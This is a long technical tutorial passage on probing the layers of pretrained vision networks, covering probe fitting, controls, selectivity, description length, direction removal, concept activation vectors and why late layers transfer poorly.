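A very large probe is also unreliable. When each image has more features than there are training images, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. High accuracy on the training images is then uninformative, which is partly why Alain and Bengio recommend using fewer features.

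Alain and Bengio describe two alternatives to averaging. One is to learn a projection onto fewer numbers, but the projection may need even more storage than the probe. The other is to keep a random selection of the numbers, always the same ones. They did this for Inception v3, another convolutional network, and kept 1,000 numbers per layer. This treated layers unequally, since a layer with 4,000 numbers kept a quarter of them, while one with 426,320 kept about one in 426. They found no simple way to make the selection fair, though 13 of the 17 layers had more than 100,000 numbers and so kept less than 1% of them.

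In a transformer, the probe's input can be the average of the patch tokens or the class token, an extra token that many transformers include to summarise the image. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the patch tokens because some of their networks had no class token. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) used the class token. This choice can change the result considerably, as can the point inside a transformer layer where the activations are taken, so a report of probe accuracy should state both.

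### Fitting the probe

The probe has the same form as the network's final classifier, *p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*), except that *h* can come from any layer. If *Wh* + *b* gives three classes the scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is cross-entropy, as in the network's own training.

Fitting the probe to *n* training images means finding the *W* and *b* that minimise

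−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *hᵢ*) + λ‖*W*‖²,

where *yᵢ* is the correct class of image *i*, and the last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. A larger λ produces a more cautious probe.

This minimisation is a convex problem, so any minimum the program finds is a global minimum. The loss for one image is log(Σ exp *s*) − *s_y*, where the sum runs over the scores *s* of all the classes and *s_y* is the score of the correct one. The activations are fixed, so each score is a linear function of the weights and constants. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and subtracting a linear term keeps it convex. The objective remains convex after averaging over the images and adding the penalty, which is also convex. Training a whole network is not a convex problem, because the weights of one layer multiply the outputs of another.

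Because the problem is convex, a poor result at one layer cannot come from an unlucky starting point if the program runs until it reaches the minimum. The penalty also ensures that a minimum exists. When a weighted sum separates the training classes perfectly, doubling all the weights always lowers the loss, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever.

Before fitting, it helps to standardise the activations by subtracting each number's average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a number that varies between 0 and 0.01 would need a weight 100 times as large as one that varies between 0 and 1 to have the same effect, and its penalty would be 10,000 times as large. Odonnat and colleagues standardised the activations, then fitted each probe with at most 1,000 steps of L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses all the training images at every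 step. They kept the same penalty strength for every layer and dataset. Choosing λ separately for each layer on the validation images takes longer but is fairer, because a layer with 2,048 numbers may need a stronger penalty than one with 256.

Fitting a probe to the last representation, with the source classes as labels, is a simple check on the whole procedure. The network's own final classifier is one of the possible probes there, so the fitted probe should do about as well as the network. If it does much worse, the likely cause is a mistake in preparing the images, storing the activations or fitting the probe.

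### Choosing a layer and reporting its accuracy

The validation images are used to choose the layer, and only then should the chosen probe classify the test images. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* test images is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an accuracy of 80% on 500 images, this is 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 76.5% to 83.5%. This interval accounts only for the random choice of test images. With few labels, the choice of training images may affect the accuracy just as much, so it is worth refitting the probe on several random selections of training images.

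Comparing two layers can be more precise, because both probes classify the same images and only their disagreements count. Suppose the probe on layer 10 is right and the probe on layer 12 is wrong for 30 of the 500 images, and the reverse is true for 18. Layer 10 is ahead by 12 images, or 2.4 points. The standard error of this difference is about √(30 + 18)/500, or 1.4 points, so the lead could still be due to chance.

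Using the test images to pick the best layer inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose the probes on all 12 layers of a network have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors on 500 test images are independent. The highest of the 12 scores will be about 83% on average, by chance. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the inflation in practice but does not remove it.

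Odonnat and colleagues tried 192 places in each of their 24-layer networks and used test accuracy to find the best one. They call the resulting improvements "oracle" gains and describe them as upper bounds. The best place in a transformer trained on labelled images beat the usual one by 8.8 points on 25,250 test photographs of food, far more than selection alone could explain. The best place in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, beat the usual one by 1.2 points on 1,880 test images of textures. A single accuracy on that test set had a standard error of about 0.9 points, so this gain may be mostly due to chance.

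Choosing a different layer for every image requires even more caution. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) found that when a probe on the last layer of DINOv2 misclassified an image, at least one of the probes on the 11 earlier layers was right 18% to 76% of the time, depending on the dataset. The paper treats these rates as theoretical, since nobody can choose the right probe for each image without knowing the answer. A high rate on a task with few classes is also weak evidence that the earlier layers hold anything extra, because eleven random guesses among ten classes would include the correct one 69% of the time.

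### The first results

Alain and Bengio began with a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They put a probe before and after every operation. In the untrained network, whose weights were still random, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the image passed through the layers. The largest improvement came from the first operation that set negative values to zero. Random layers can make digits easier to classify, so good probe accuracy does not establish that the network learned anything useful in training. After training, the error fell at every step except one, where it rose slightly.

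They then probed a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, after averaging each layer's output over its positions. The table groups the network's 16 blocks by output size. Each probe chose among 1,000 classes, and the error is the share of validation images it misclassified.

| Blocks | Shape of the output | Numbers before averaging | Numbers after averaging | Error at the first and last block of the group |
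|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 28 × 28 × 256 | 200,704 | 256 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 512 | 0.87, 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.31 |

The error fell from 0.94 at the first block to 0.31 at the last, and it rose only once, by 0.01 between blocks 7 and 8. Alain and Bengio had not expected the error to fall so steadily, because the loss rewards separable classes only at the end of the network.

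The later probes had an advantage, since they received up to eight times as many numbers. But this cannot explain most of the drop, because 0.53 of the total 0.63 occurred between blocks of the same size. Averaging may also have made the early blocks look worse than they were, because it discards their information about where edges and colours are and keeps only how much of each the picture contains.

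Inception v3 gave a similar curve after two weeks of training. This network has a second classifier attached partway through to help with training. Alain and Bengio used the probes to test whether this side branch learned faster than the main one, and found that it was slightly ahead.

In their last experiment, they used probes to find a fault that was not visible in the training loss. They built a network for MNIST with 128 layers of 128 units each, deliberately too deep to train normally, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half of the layers. This let the network learn, and they expected the second half to become useful first and the first half perhaps later. The probes showed that the first half remained unused. Its weights were not zero, but no useful signal passed through it.

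This fault was artificial, and a downloaded network that performs well on its source task is unlikely to have one so severe. The experiment is still relevant to failed transfer, because it shows that a network can have layers that contribute nothing without this being apparent from its overall performance.

### Information and ease of reading

The falling error in ResNet-50 may suggest that the deeper layers contain more information about the picture. They cannot, because each block computes its output from the previous block's output alone. Alain and Bengio explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

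*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *X* be the correct label, *Y* an early layer and *Z* a later one. The later layer then reveals at most as much about the label as the early one does. Their example is a photograph of the savannah that may or may not contain a lion. The label is at most one bit of information, and all of it is already in the pixels. They print the picture's file as rows of digits and letters next to the picture itself. The rows contain more information, but only the picture would warn a person in time.

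A layer can lose information and still make the label easier for a linear probe to predict. For example, suppose a representation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, each either 1 or −1, and the label is whether they are equal. The two numbers determine the label, but no weighted sum of them separates the classes, and the best linear probe classifies only three of the four combinations correctly. Suppose the next layer has two units, one equal to *a* + *b* and the other to −*a* − *b*, with negative values set to zero. When *a* and *b* are equal, one unit is 2 and the other is 0, and when they differ, both units are 0. The sum of the units therefore separates the classes. But the new layer gives the same output for *a* = 1, *b* = −1 as for *a* = −1, *b* = 1, so it has lost the information about which number was positive.

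A low probe score means that a weighted sum of the layer's activations, or of their average if the program averaged them, cannot recover the label. The activations may still contain the information in a form that needs further processing. This makes little difference to someone who plans to train only a new linear classifier, because that classifier has the same limitation as the probe. It matters more to someone willing to retrain the layers above, since those layers might do the processing.

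The inequality holds only when the later layer gets all its input through the earlier one. In the 128-layer network, the added connection let the input bypass the first half, so the second half could contain information that had been lost by the end of the first half.

### What averaging discards, and attentive probes

An average over positions measures how strongly a feature responds overall but not where, and small objects barely affect it. Suppose a bird's beak fills 4 of 196 patches, and one number in the representation is 5 in those patches and 0 in all the others. Its average is 20/196, or about 0.1. A picture without a beak would have almost the same average if the number were 0.1 in every patch. Rearranging the patches also leaves the average unchanged, so the arrangement of the parts is lost unless the patch tokens carry information about position.

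An attentive probe learns how much weight to give each patch. The simplest kind has a learned list of numbers *u*, called a query. For a patch with representation *xᵢ*, it computes

*aᵢ* = exp(*u*·*xᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*·*xⱼ*), and then *h* = Σᵢ *aᵢxᵢ*,

where *u*·*xᵢ* is the sum of the products of matching entries. An ordinary linear classifier then uses *h*. If *u* is all zeros, every patch has the same weight and *h* is the plain average. If the query gives the four beak patches 90% of the total weight, the pooled number in the example rises from 0.1 to 4.5.

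*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many such probes on frozen networks, including a transformer trained by MAE, which hides patches of a picture and trains the network to reconstruct them. On ImageNet, a linear probe on this transformer reached 66.7% accuracy using the averaged patches and 67.7% using the class token. A single query, which adds only 768 weights, raised accuracy to 71.7%, and the paper's own design with many queries reached 75.6%. Fine-tuning the whole network reached 83.6%, so the linear probe had considerably understated how useful the pretrained network was.

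The next table shows how much this design improved on a linear probe for five transformers. The linear probe used the class token, except for DiT, where it used the average of the patches.

| Network | Pretraining task | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | Removing noise, to generate images | 32.7% | 57.0% |
| SimMIM, base size | Reconstructing hidden patches | 51.5% | 65.1% |
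| MAE, base size | Reconstructing hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| CLIP, large size | Matching images with text | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| DINOv2, base size | Learning from images without labels | 83.2% | 84.0% |

The improvement was largest for networks whose pretraining objective applied to individual patches, because such training doesn't require any one token to summarise the whole picture. The choice of probe can reverse the ranking of two networks. With a linear probe, MAE scored 67.7% and BYOL, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, scored 74.3%. With the attentive probe, MAE scored 75.6% and BYOL 75.1%.

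If a linear probe on the averaged patches fails and an attentive probe succeeds, the layer probably contains the necessary features, and averaging hid them. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) checks this more directly by averaging only the patches inside a region that people have marked as containing the target. This check is useful only for diagnosis, because new images don't come with marked regions.

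The weights of an attentive probe also show which parts of the picture it uses. In *Attention, Please!*, queries that concentrated on the object contributed more to accuracy than queries that spread their weight widely. In a probe with eight queries, different queries tended to focus on different parts of an animal, such as the tail, beak and feet.

A weighted average still ignores the order of the patches. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, tested a probe that learns an order in which to read the patches and gives each position in that order its own influence. On ImageNet with an MAE network, it reached 70.33%, 5.55 points better than the best fixed order. For DINOv2, the class token was the more important source.

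*Beyond the Final Layer* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, 2026) also combines layers, using attention over the class token and the averaged patches from every layer. Across 20 datasets, its accuracy was on average 5.54 points higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer. This is useful for building a classifier, but a single probe on all the layers doesn't show how accuracy changes with depth.

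The disadvantage of attentive probes is that fitting them is no longer a convex problem, because the learned weights on the patches multiply the learned weights of the classifier. The result can therefore depend on the starting point and the length of training. In *Attention, Please!*, adding a learned linear transformation between the average and the classifier raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. A linear classifier can already compute anything that it could compute with a linear transformation before it, so the extra 1.3 points must have come from differences in training. A difference of that size between two layers would be weak evidence that their representations differ.

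It therefore makes sense to start with linear probes on the averaged features and on the class token, if there is one, and to add an attentive probe if these do badly. A more flexible probe is more likely to have learned the task itself instead of relying on information that was already easy to read from the layer.

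## Testing what a probe result shows about the network

Suppose a linear probe on the last representation predicts the shape of a bird's beak with 88% accuracy. Someone could conclude that the layer contains information about beaks, that a weighted sum of its activations recovers this information, or that the network relies on that information to name the bird. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

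The easiest claim to establish is that a layer contains information about a property. Any classifier can show this, however complicated, if it predicts the label from the layer better than guessing on new images. The claim is weak, since the pixels contain the information as well. Showing that the property is linearly readable requires a linear classifier and controls that rule out other routes to a high score, such as recognising the species and memorising one beak shape for each. Showing that the network uses the property requires changing the representation or the picture and checking whether the network's output changes. A network can ignore a property that a probe reads perfectly, and it can also use one that no linear probe can read at that layer, because later layers may process it further.

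Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, that a probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with. If 85% of the birds have pointed beaks, always guessing "pointed" does almost as well as a probe with 88% accuracy. If a network trained specifically to recognise beaks reaches only 89%, the probe's accuracy is about as good as anyone could expect. It helps to know both figures before interpreting the probe.

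### The same probe on an untrained network

Another comparison is with a network of the same design whose weights are still random. For each layer *l*, one fits the same probe to both networks, using the same images, and computes

gain(*l*) = accuracy(trained, *l*) − accuracy(untrained, *l*).

A positive gain over an untrained network is evidence that pretraining made the label easier to read. Without this comparison, researchers can credit pretraining with an improvement that random layers also produce, as they did in Alain and Bengio's experiment with handwritten digits. Random weights differ from one start to the next, so the comparison is worth repeating with several untrained copies.

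The gain can also be negative. If it is positive in the middle layers and negative in the last, the network probably learned to represent the property during pretraining but lost it by the last layer, which would be useful to know when a transfer has failed. A small positive gain is harder to interpret, because an untrained network may already score close to the maximum. This happened in some of the language experiments that led to the next control.

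### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes on ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers. The probes use these numbers to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, each word has. A probe might succeed because ELMo represents grammar, or because the probe recognises individual words and memorises a tag for each.

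To separate the two explanations, they made a control task. Each distinct word received a random tag and kept it wherever it occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. These tags follow no grammar, and a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy(real labels) − accuracy(control labels).

A linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points (97.2 − 71.2), while a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units had 4.5 (97.3 − 92.8). The more flexible probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is commonly used to limit overfitting, did not help.

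The next table compares ELMo's two upper layers with an untrained network that received the same word representations as input.

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: accuracy | Hidden-layer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

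The second layer has lower accuracy than the first and about the same accuracy as the untrained network, but it has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe there gets some of its accuracy from word identity. A half-point difference in accuracy between two layers is therefore a poor basis for deciding which represents a property better.

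*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that a control task is unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control, so the ideal solution to the control is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart will help any probe memorise, so low selectivity may be partly due to the layer.

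### Random labels for images

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Labels for whole images present the same difficulty because a photograph, unlike a word, normally appears only once.

Image researchers have usually shuffled labels among pictures as a control. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) did this with the training labels for transformers of three sizes, and the probes then scored 0.02% to 0.20% on test images, where chance was 0.1%. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found similarly poor control accuracy in a model that handles images and text, on tasks such as naming dog breeds and counting objects. In *To See or To Please* (2026), which also examines such models, probes trained on random labels never exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.53, while probes on the same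 layers distinguished real pictures from noise with at least 0.99 accuracy.

These results offer limited reassurance because, when the shuffling is independent for each image and the test images are new, no probe of any size can beat chance on average. A chance-level score therefore helps rule out a leak between training and test images, but it does not measure the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity is then little more than accuracy minus chance. For example, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports selectivity above 25 points at one token position and below 10 at another, but the plain accuracies would have shown nearly the same difference.

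A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control needs groups that appear in both the training and the test images. For beaks, one could assign each species a random beak shape and label all its photographs with that shape. If the probe scores 88% on real beak shapes and 84% on random ones, selectivity is only 4 points, and the probe may mostly be recognising species. If it scores 55% on the random ones, memorising species cannot explain the 88%. A simpler check is to leave some species out of the training images and test the probe on those.

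The control can also target a known confound, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does for language models. Its labels depended partly on each state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. With photographs from several cameras, one could shuffle labels within each camera. The control probe could then beat chance only by recognising the camera, and the real probe would have to do better than the control.

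### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how many labels the probe needed. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. Sending a label takes −log₂ *p* bits if the probe gives it probability *p*, which is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9.

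The receiver does not have the probe, so the cost must include it in some way. In the version called the online code, sender and receiver both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and use it to encode the next block. If there are *K* classes and the blocks end at images *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S, the total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ *pᵢ*(*yⱼ* | *hⱼ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* images, *i* runs from 1 to *S* − 1, and *j* runs over the images in the next block. The first block costs the same for every layer, because no probe exists yet.

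Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 1,000 images, split into blocks that end at images 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Encoding the labels in the first block takes 100 × log₂ 10 = 332 bits. Suppose also that the labels in the other three blocks need an average of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 bits each with a probe on layer 10, and 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5 with a probe on layer 12. The totals are 332 + 150 + 200 + 300 = 982 bits for layer 10 and 332 + 300 + 400 + 300 = 1,332 bits for layer 12. Both probes end up equally good, but the one on layer 10 needs fewer labels to get there, which matters to someone with only a few hundred labelled images.

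Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and its results agreed well with those of the online code. On ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's representation does not depend on the sentence, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer represented the random tags better, but the online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, and description length in none. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In one comparison, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits.

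Description length and selectivity can still rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer had the shorter code for parts of speech, 96 kilobits against 115, but its second layer had the higher selectivity. Any regularity that helps to predict the label, including word identity, shortens the code, whereas selectivity is lower when words are easy to memorise from a layer. Description length seems more suitable for choosing the layer on which to train a new classifier, provided that the new images have the same regularities.

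Both measures come from language research, and there is less evidence from images. Voita and Titov mention experiments by Blier and Ollivier on two datasets of small images, in which the variational code compressed much worse than the online code. The online code is also simpler, because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times. However, its early probes need strong regularisation, because a single label with a predicted probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits to the code length.

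### Linear and non-linear probes

The main argument for linear probes is that a more flexible probe can perform computation that the network has not yet done. In the earlier example, where the label was whether two numbers were equal, a probe with a hidden layer would learn the next layer's processing step and so succeed one layer too early. Its success would correctly show that the information was present but wrongly suggest that the network had already computed the answer.

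Belinkov explains that Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the most powerful probe is best for estimating how much information a layer contains, since a weaker one can only underestimate it. Some information is hard to reach with simple probes. On a second task, finding which word in a sentence another word depends on, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe scored 91.0% and a probe with two hidden layers scored 92.8%, even after they tuned both with selectivity in mind.

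Advocates of linear and non-linear probes are mostly answering different questions. Non-linear probes test whether a property is present in a layer, while linear probes test whether it can be read out linearly. Belinkov advises reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity when comparing probes. When the two kinds of probe agree, the choice hardly matters. In one experiment in *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies small sequence models, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the non-linear probe 0.969. When only the non-linear probe succeeds, the result is evidence that the property is present, but not that it is linearly readable. Neither probe can establish whether the network uses the property.

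### Removing a direction

To test use, one can delete the property from the representation and let the network finish its computation. A two-class linear probe has a single list of weights, which is a direction in the representation. If *w* is that direction scaled to length 1, then

*x*′ = *x* − *w*(*w*·*x*)

removes the part of *x* that lies along it. With *x* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), *w*·*x* = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so *x*′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe now gets nothing from *x*′, since *w*·*x*′ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

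The effect on the output depends on the rest of the network. Suppose *x* is the last representation and one class has the weights (1, 1), so its score falls from 3 to 0.2. Another class with the weights (0.8, −0.6) scores 1 both before and after, because its weights are at right angles to *w*. The probe detects the property equally well in both cases, but only the first class's score depends on it. If *x* comes from an earlier layer, the class scores can't be calculated directly from it, so one has to run *x*′ through the remaining layers and compare accuracy, or the probability of each class, with the original.

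Removal can also do damage unrelated to the property. If *w*·*x* is usually about 1.5, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Subtracting *w*(*w*·*x* − 1.5) instead sets it to its average, which disturbs the later layers less. In the example this gives (1.7, 0.6). Removing random directions, with changes of the same size, shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would cause.

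A small effect is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the same property in several directions. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs a property, and recommends training a new probe after the removal. If that probe still succeeds, the property is still there, and one can remove the new direction and repeat. Belinkov describes how Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from language models this way and found that properties probes had read accurately did not always matter much to the model's own task. Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier found a case where such a property did matter. When they adjusted a language model's activations in the direction that helped a probe for singular and plural, the model did better on sentences that tested subject-verb agreement.

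Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy provide perhaps the clearest evidence that a network can represent a property without using it. They trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still predict the property from the models' representations. An image network may likewise represent the colour of the sky even if none of its classes depends on it.

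### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) test the effect of slightly increasing a property rather than removing it. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups at one layer. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, *v*.

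For an image with activations *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the score that the rest of the network gives to "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to stripes is

*S* = ∇*h*(*x*)·*v*,

the rate at which the score changes as the activations move a little way along *v*. The final measure, called the TCAV score, is the share of zebra images for which *S* is positive. If the score for "zebra" rises for 80 of 100 zebra images, the result is 0.8.

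A vector built from random pictures can also score high by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures for comparison each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. This test excluded a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras at one layer. Another check is to build vectors from two sets of random pictures and see how extreme their scores become.

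The test for significance is easy to pass with so many runs. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error over 500 runs is about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 would count as significant although the concept hardly matters. The score also uses only the sign of *S*, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. At the last representation, *h* is a weighted sum, so *S* is the same for every image. The score there is always 0 or 1, which makes it uninformative, and the size of *S* is more useful.

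Concept vectors can help explain errors. Kim and colleagues applied them to a network that graded damage to the retina from diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4. It often graded mild damage, level 1, as level 2. One concept that raised its score for level 1 was a type of aneurysm that doctors associate more with level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight at level 1. The method can also work with small sets of pictures. With 30 per concept, they found that arms mattered more than other concepts for recognising dumbbells, presumably because the source photographs often showed someone holding one.

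### Correlated labels and balanced test images

All these tests depend on labels that track the intended property and not something correlated with it. Suppose someone trains a probe to separate ducks from pheasants, using images where 90% of the ducks are on water and 90% of the pheasants are on land. A probe that uses only the background scores 90%, so it looks better than a probe that uses the bird itself but is wrong 15% of the time.

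The ranking of the two probes reverses when the test images are balanced. On a test set with 250 images each of ducks on water, ducks on land, pheasants on water and pheasants on land, the background probe's accuracy falls to 50%, and it misclassifies every duck on land. The other probe's accuracy stays at 85%. Reporting accuracy for each of the four groups makes it obvious that the first probe relies on the background.

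The first probe may have failed because it relied on water, which predicted its training labels better than the birds did, so its failure does not establish that the layer lacks information about ducks. If a new probe trained on balanced images reaches 85%, the layer had the information all along. When balanced images are scarce, the control in *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on language models, is a partial substitute. It compares the probe with the strongest classifier that one can build from the surface differences between two sets of examples. For the birds, that classifier could be trained on the same pictures with the bird covered up.

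The same problem affects tests of whether the network uses a concept. A "duck" direction learned from unbalanced images is partly a water direction, so removing it may lower accuracy even if the network uses only the water. The pictures used to learn a concept can also be misleading. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a concept learned from photographs of chief executives, the top three were pinstripes.

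They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the correlation between caption and picture. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions. The networks recognised cabs from the picture even when the training captions were always correct. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption, and accuracy without captions was higher when the training captions had been less reliable. The concept scores followed the same pattern. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, were much less helpful. Fifty people used them to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Removing the caption directly tests whether the network uses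 it and needs no probe, so this kind of test is often the best place to start when the suspected cue is easy to cover or replace.

### How much confidence a probe justifies

If a linear probe beats its controls on balanced target images, the layer probably makes the property easy to read in images of that kind. If removing the property also lowers the network's accuracy more than removing random directions does, the network probably relies on it. These results are good evidence about one property but much weaker evidence that the network will work on the next set of images, where another feature may fail or the property may look different.

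One could try to predict failure itself by fitting a probe to separate activations that precede failures from those that don't. Mahato and Ren (*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, 2026) tested this on OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it in a simulator on five tasks, 20 times each. With normal images, it completed 57 of the 100 attempts. When they covered part of the image with a black rectangle, it completed 17.

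The researchers left the model unchanged, recorded activations at layers 8, 10 and 16 of its 32 language-model layers, and fitted a linear probe at each to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. In the failed attempts with the rectangle, the layer-16 probe had an AUROC of 0.972. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen step shortly before failure higher than a randomly chosen earlier step, and guessing gives 0.5. The layer-8 probe scored 0.952 and the layer-10 probe scored 0.801. A method that measured only how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496.

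The figure of 0.972 is less impressive than it seems, because the runs used for fitting and testing had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The probe may have been recognising situations from the fitting runs. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the steps before failure are separable in hindsight. The labels were also imprecise, because the time of each failure was set by simple rules that nobody checked by hand. If no rule applied, the failure was recorded as happening when time ran out. A probe that detected only how far an attempt had progressed would do well on those cases without detecting anything wrong.

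The layer-16 probe, without refitting, scored 0.689 on images shifted horizontally or vertically. That is better than chance, so the probe was not responding only to the black rectangle, but it could still have been responding to poor image quality in general. Changing the colours caused no failures, so those images could not be used to test the probe.

Used as an alarm, the same probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt on normal images. This is partly because Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from those same runs. Some warnings may have been justified, since the model failed in 43 of the 100 attempts. A higher threshold would give fewer warnings but miss more failures, and Mahato and Ren did not measure that trade-off on independent runs.

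This kind of probe is promising but not yet a reliable warning. Mahato and Ren propose a stricter test, with new starting positions and seeds, failure times checked by people, and a threshold set on separate data. They also propose comparing the probe with detectors that use only the images, to find out whether the activations help. For a reused image classifier, a similar test would fit the probe to the classifier's errors on images from some cameras or places, then count missed errors and false alarms on images from others.

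## Why the last layers can be worse for a new task

When Alain and Bengio probed a ResNet-50 for the source classes, the error fell almost steadily up to the last block. When probes predict other classes, or when the images look unlike the source data, accuracy sometimes peaks at an earlier layer and then declines. The way networks learn is a plausible explanation, but researchers disagree about how often this happens in the networks people download.

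### How training for fixed classes discards detail

The loss depends only on the class scores, so preserving the differences between two images of one class does not reduce it. Moving the classes apart keeps reducing the loss even once every training image is classified correctly. For example, raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Over a long training run, images of one class tend to draw together and the classes tend to separate.

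Suppose a network has learned to tell dogs from cats, and someone wants to reuse it to tell spaniels from terriers. In a middle layer, the average activations for the two breeds are 4 units apart along some direction. Dogs of each breed vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, because of pose and lighting. If this variation follows a normal distribution, a boundary halfway between the averages classifies 98% of the dogs correctly. Now suppose the later layers reduce the distance between the averages to 0.4 and leave the variation within each breed unchanged. A boundary halfway between the new averages classifies only 58% of the dogs correctly, even though the network still tells dogs from cats just as well.

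Accuracy on the new task falls when the differences the task depends on shrink more than other differences do. If the variation within each breed had also fallen by a factor of ten, a probe with weights ten times as large would still reach 98%.

The extreme case is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the last-layer representations of the images in each class gather around the average for that class. Real networks only approach full collapse, but if they reached it, every image in a "dog" class would have the same representation, and no classifier could recover the breed from it.

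Collapse also reduces the number of directions in which the representations vary. If ten classes occupy ten points, at most nine independent directions remain after subtracting the overall average. A trained network always keeps a little variation in other directions, so a useful measure has to ignore very small amounts. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) used the numerical rank, which is the number of singular values of the covariance matrix of a layer's activations that are greater than a thousandth of the largest one. These singular values are the variances along the matrix's principal directions.

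For example, if a layer has the singular values 50, 10, 2, 0.06 and 0.01, the threshold is 0.05 and the numerical rank is 4. If a later layer has the values 80, 20, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, the threshold is 0.08 and the rank is 2.

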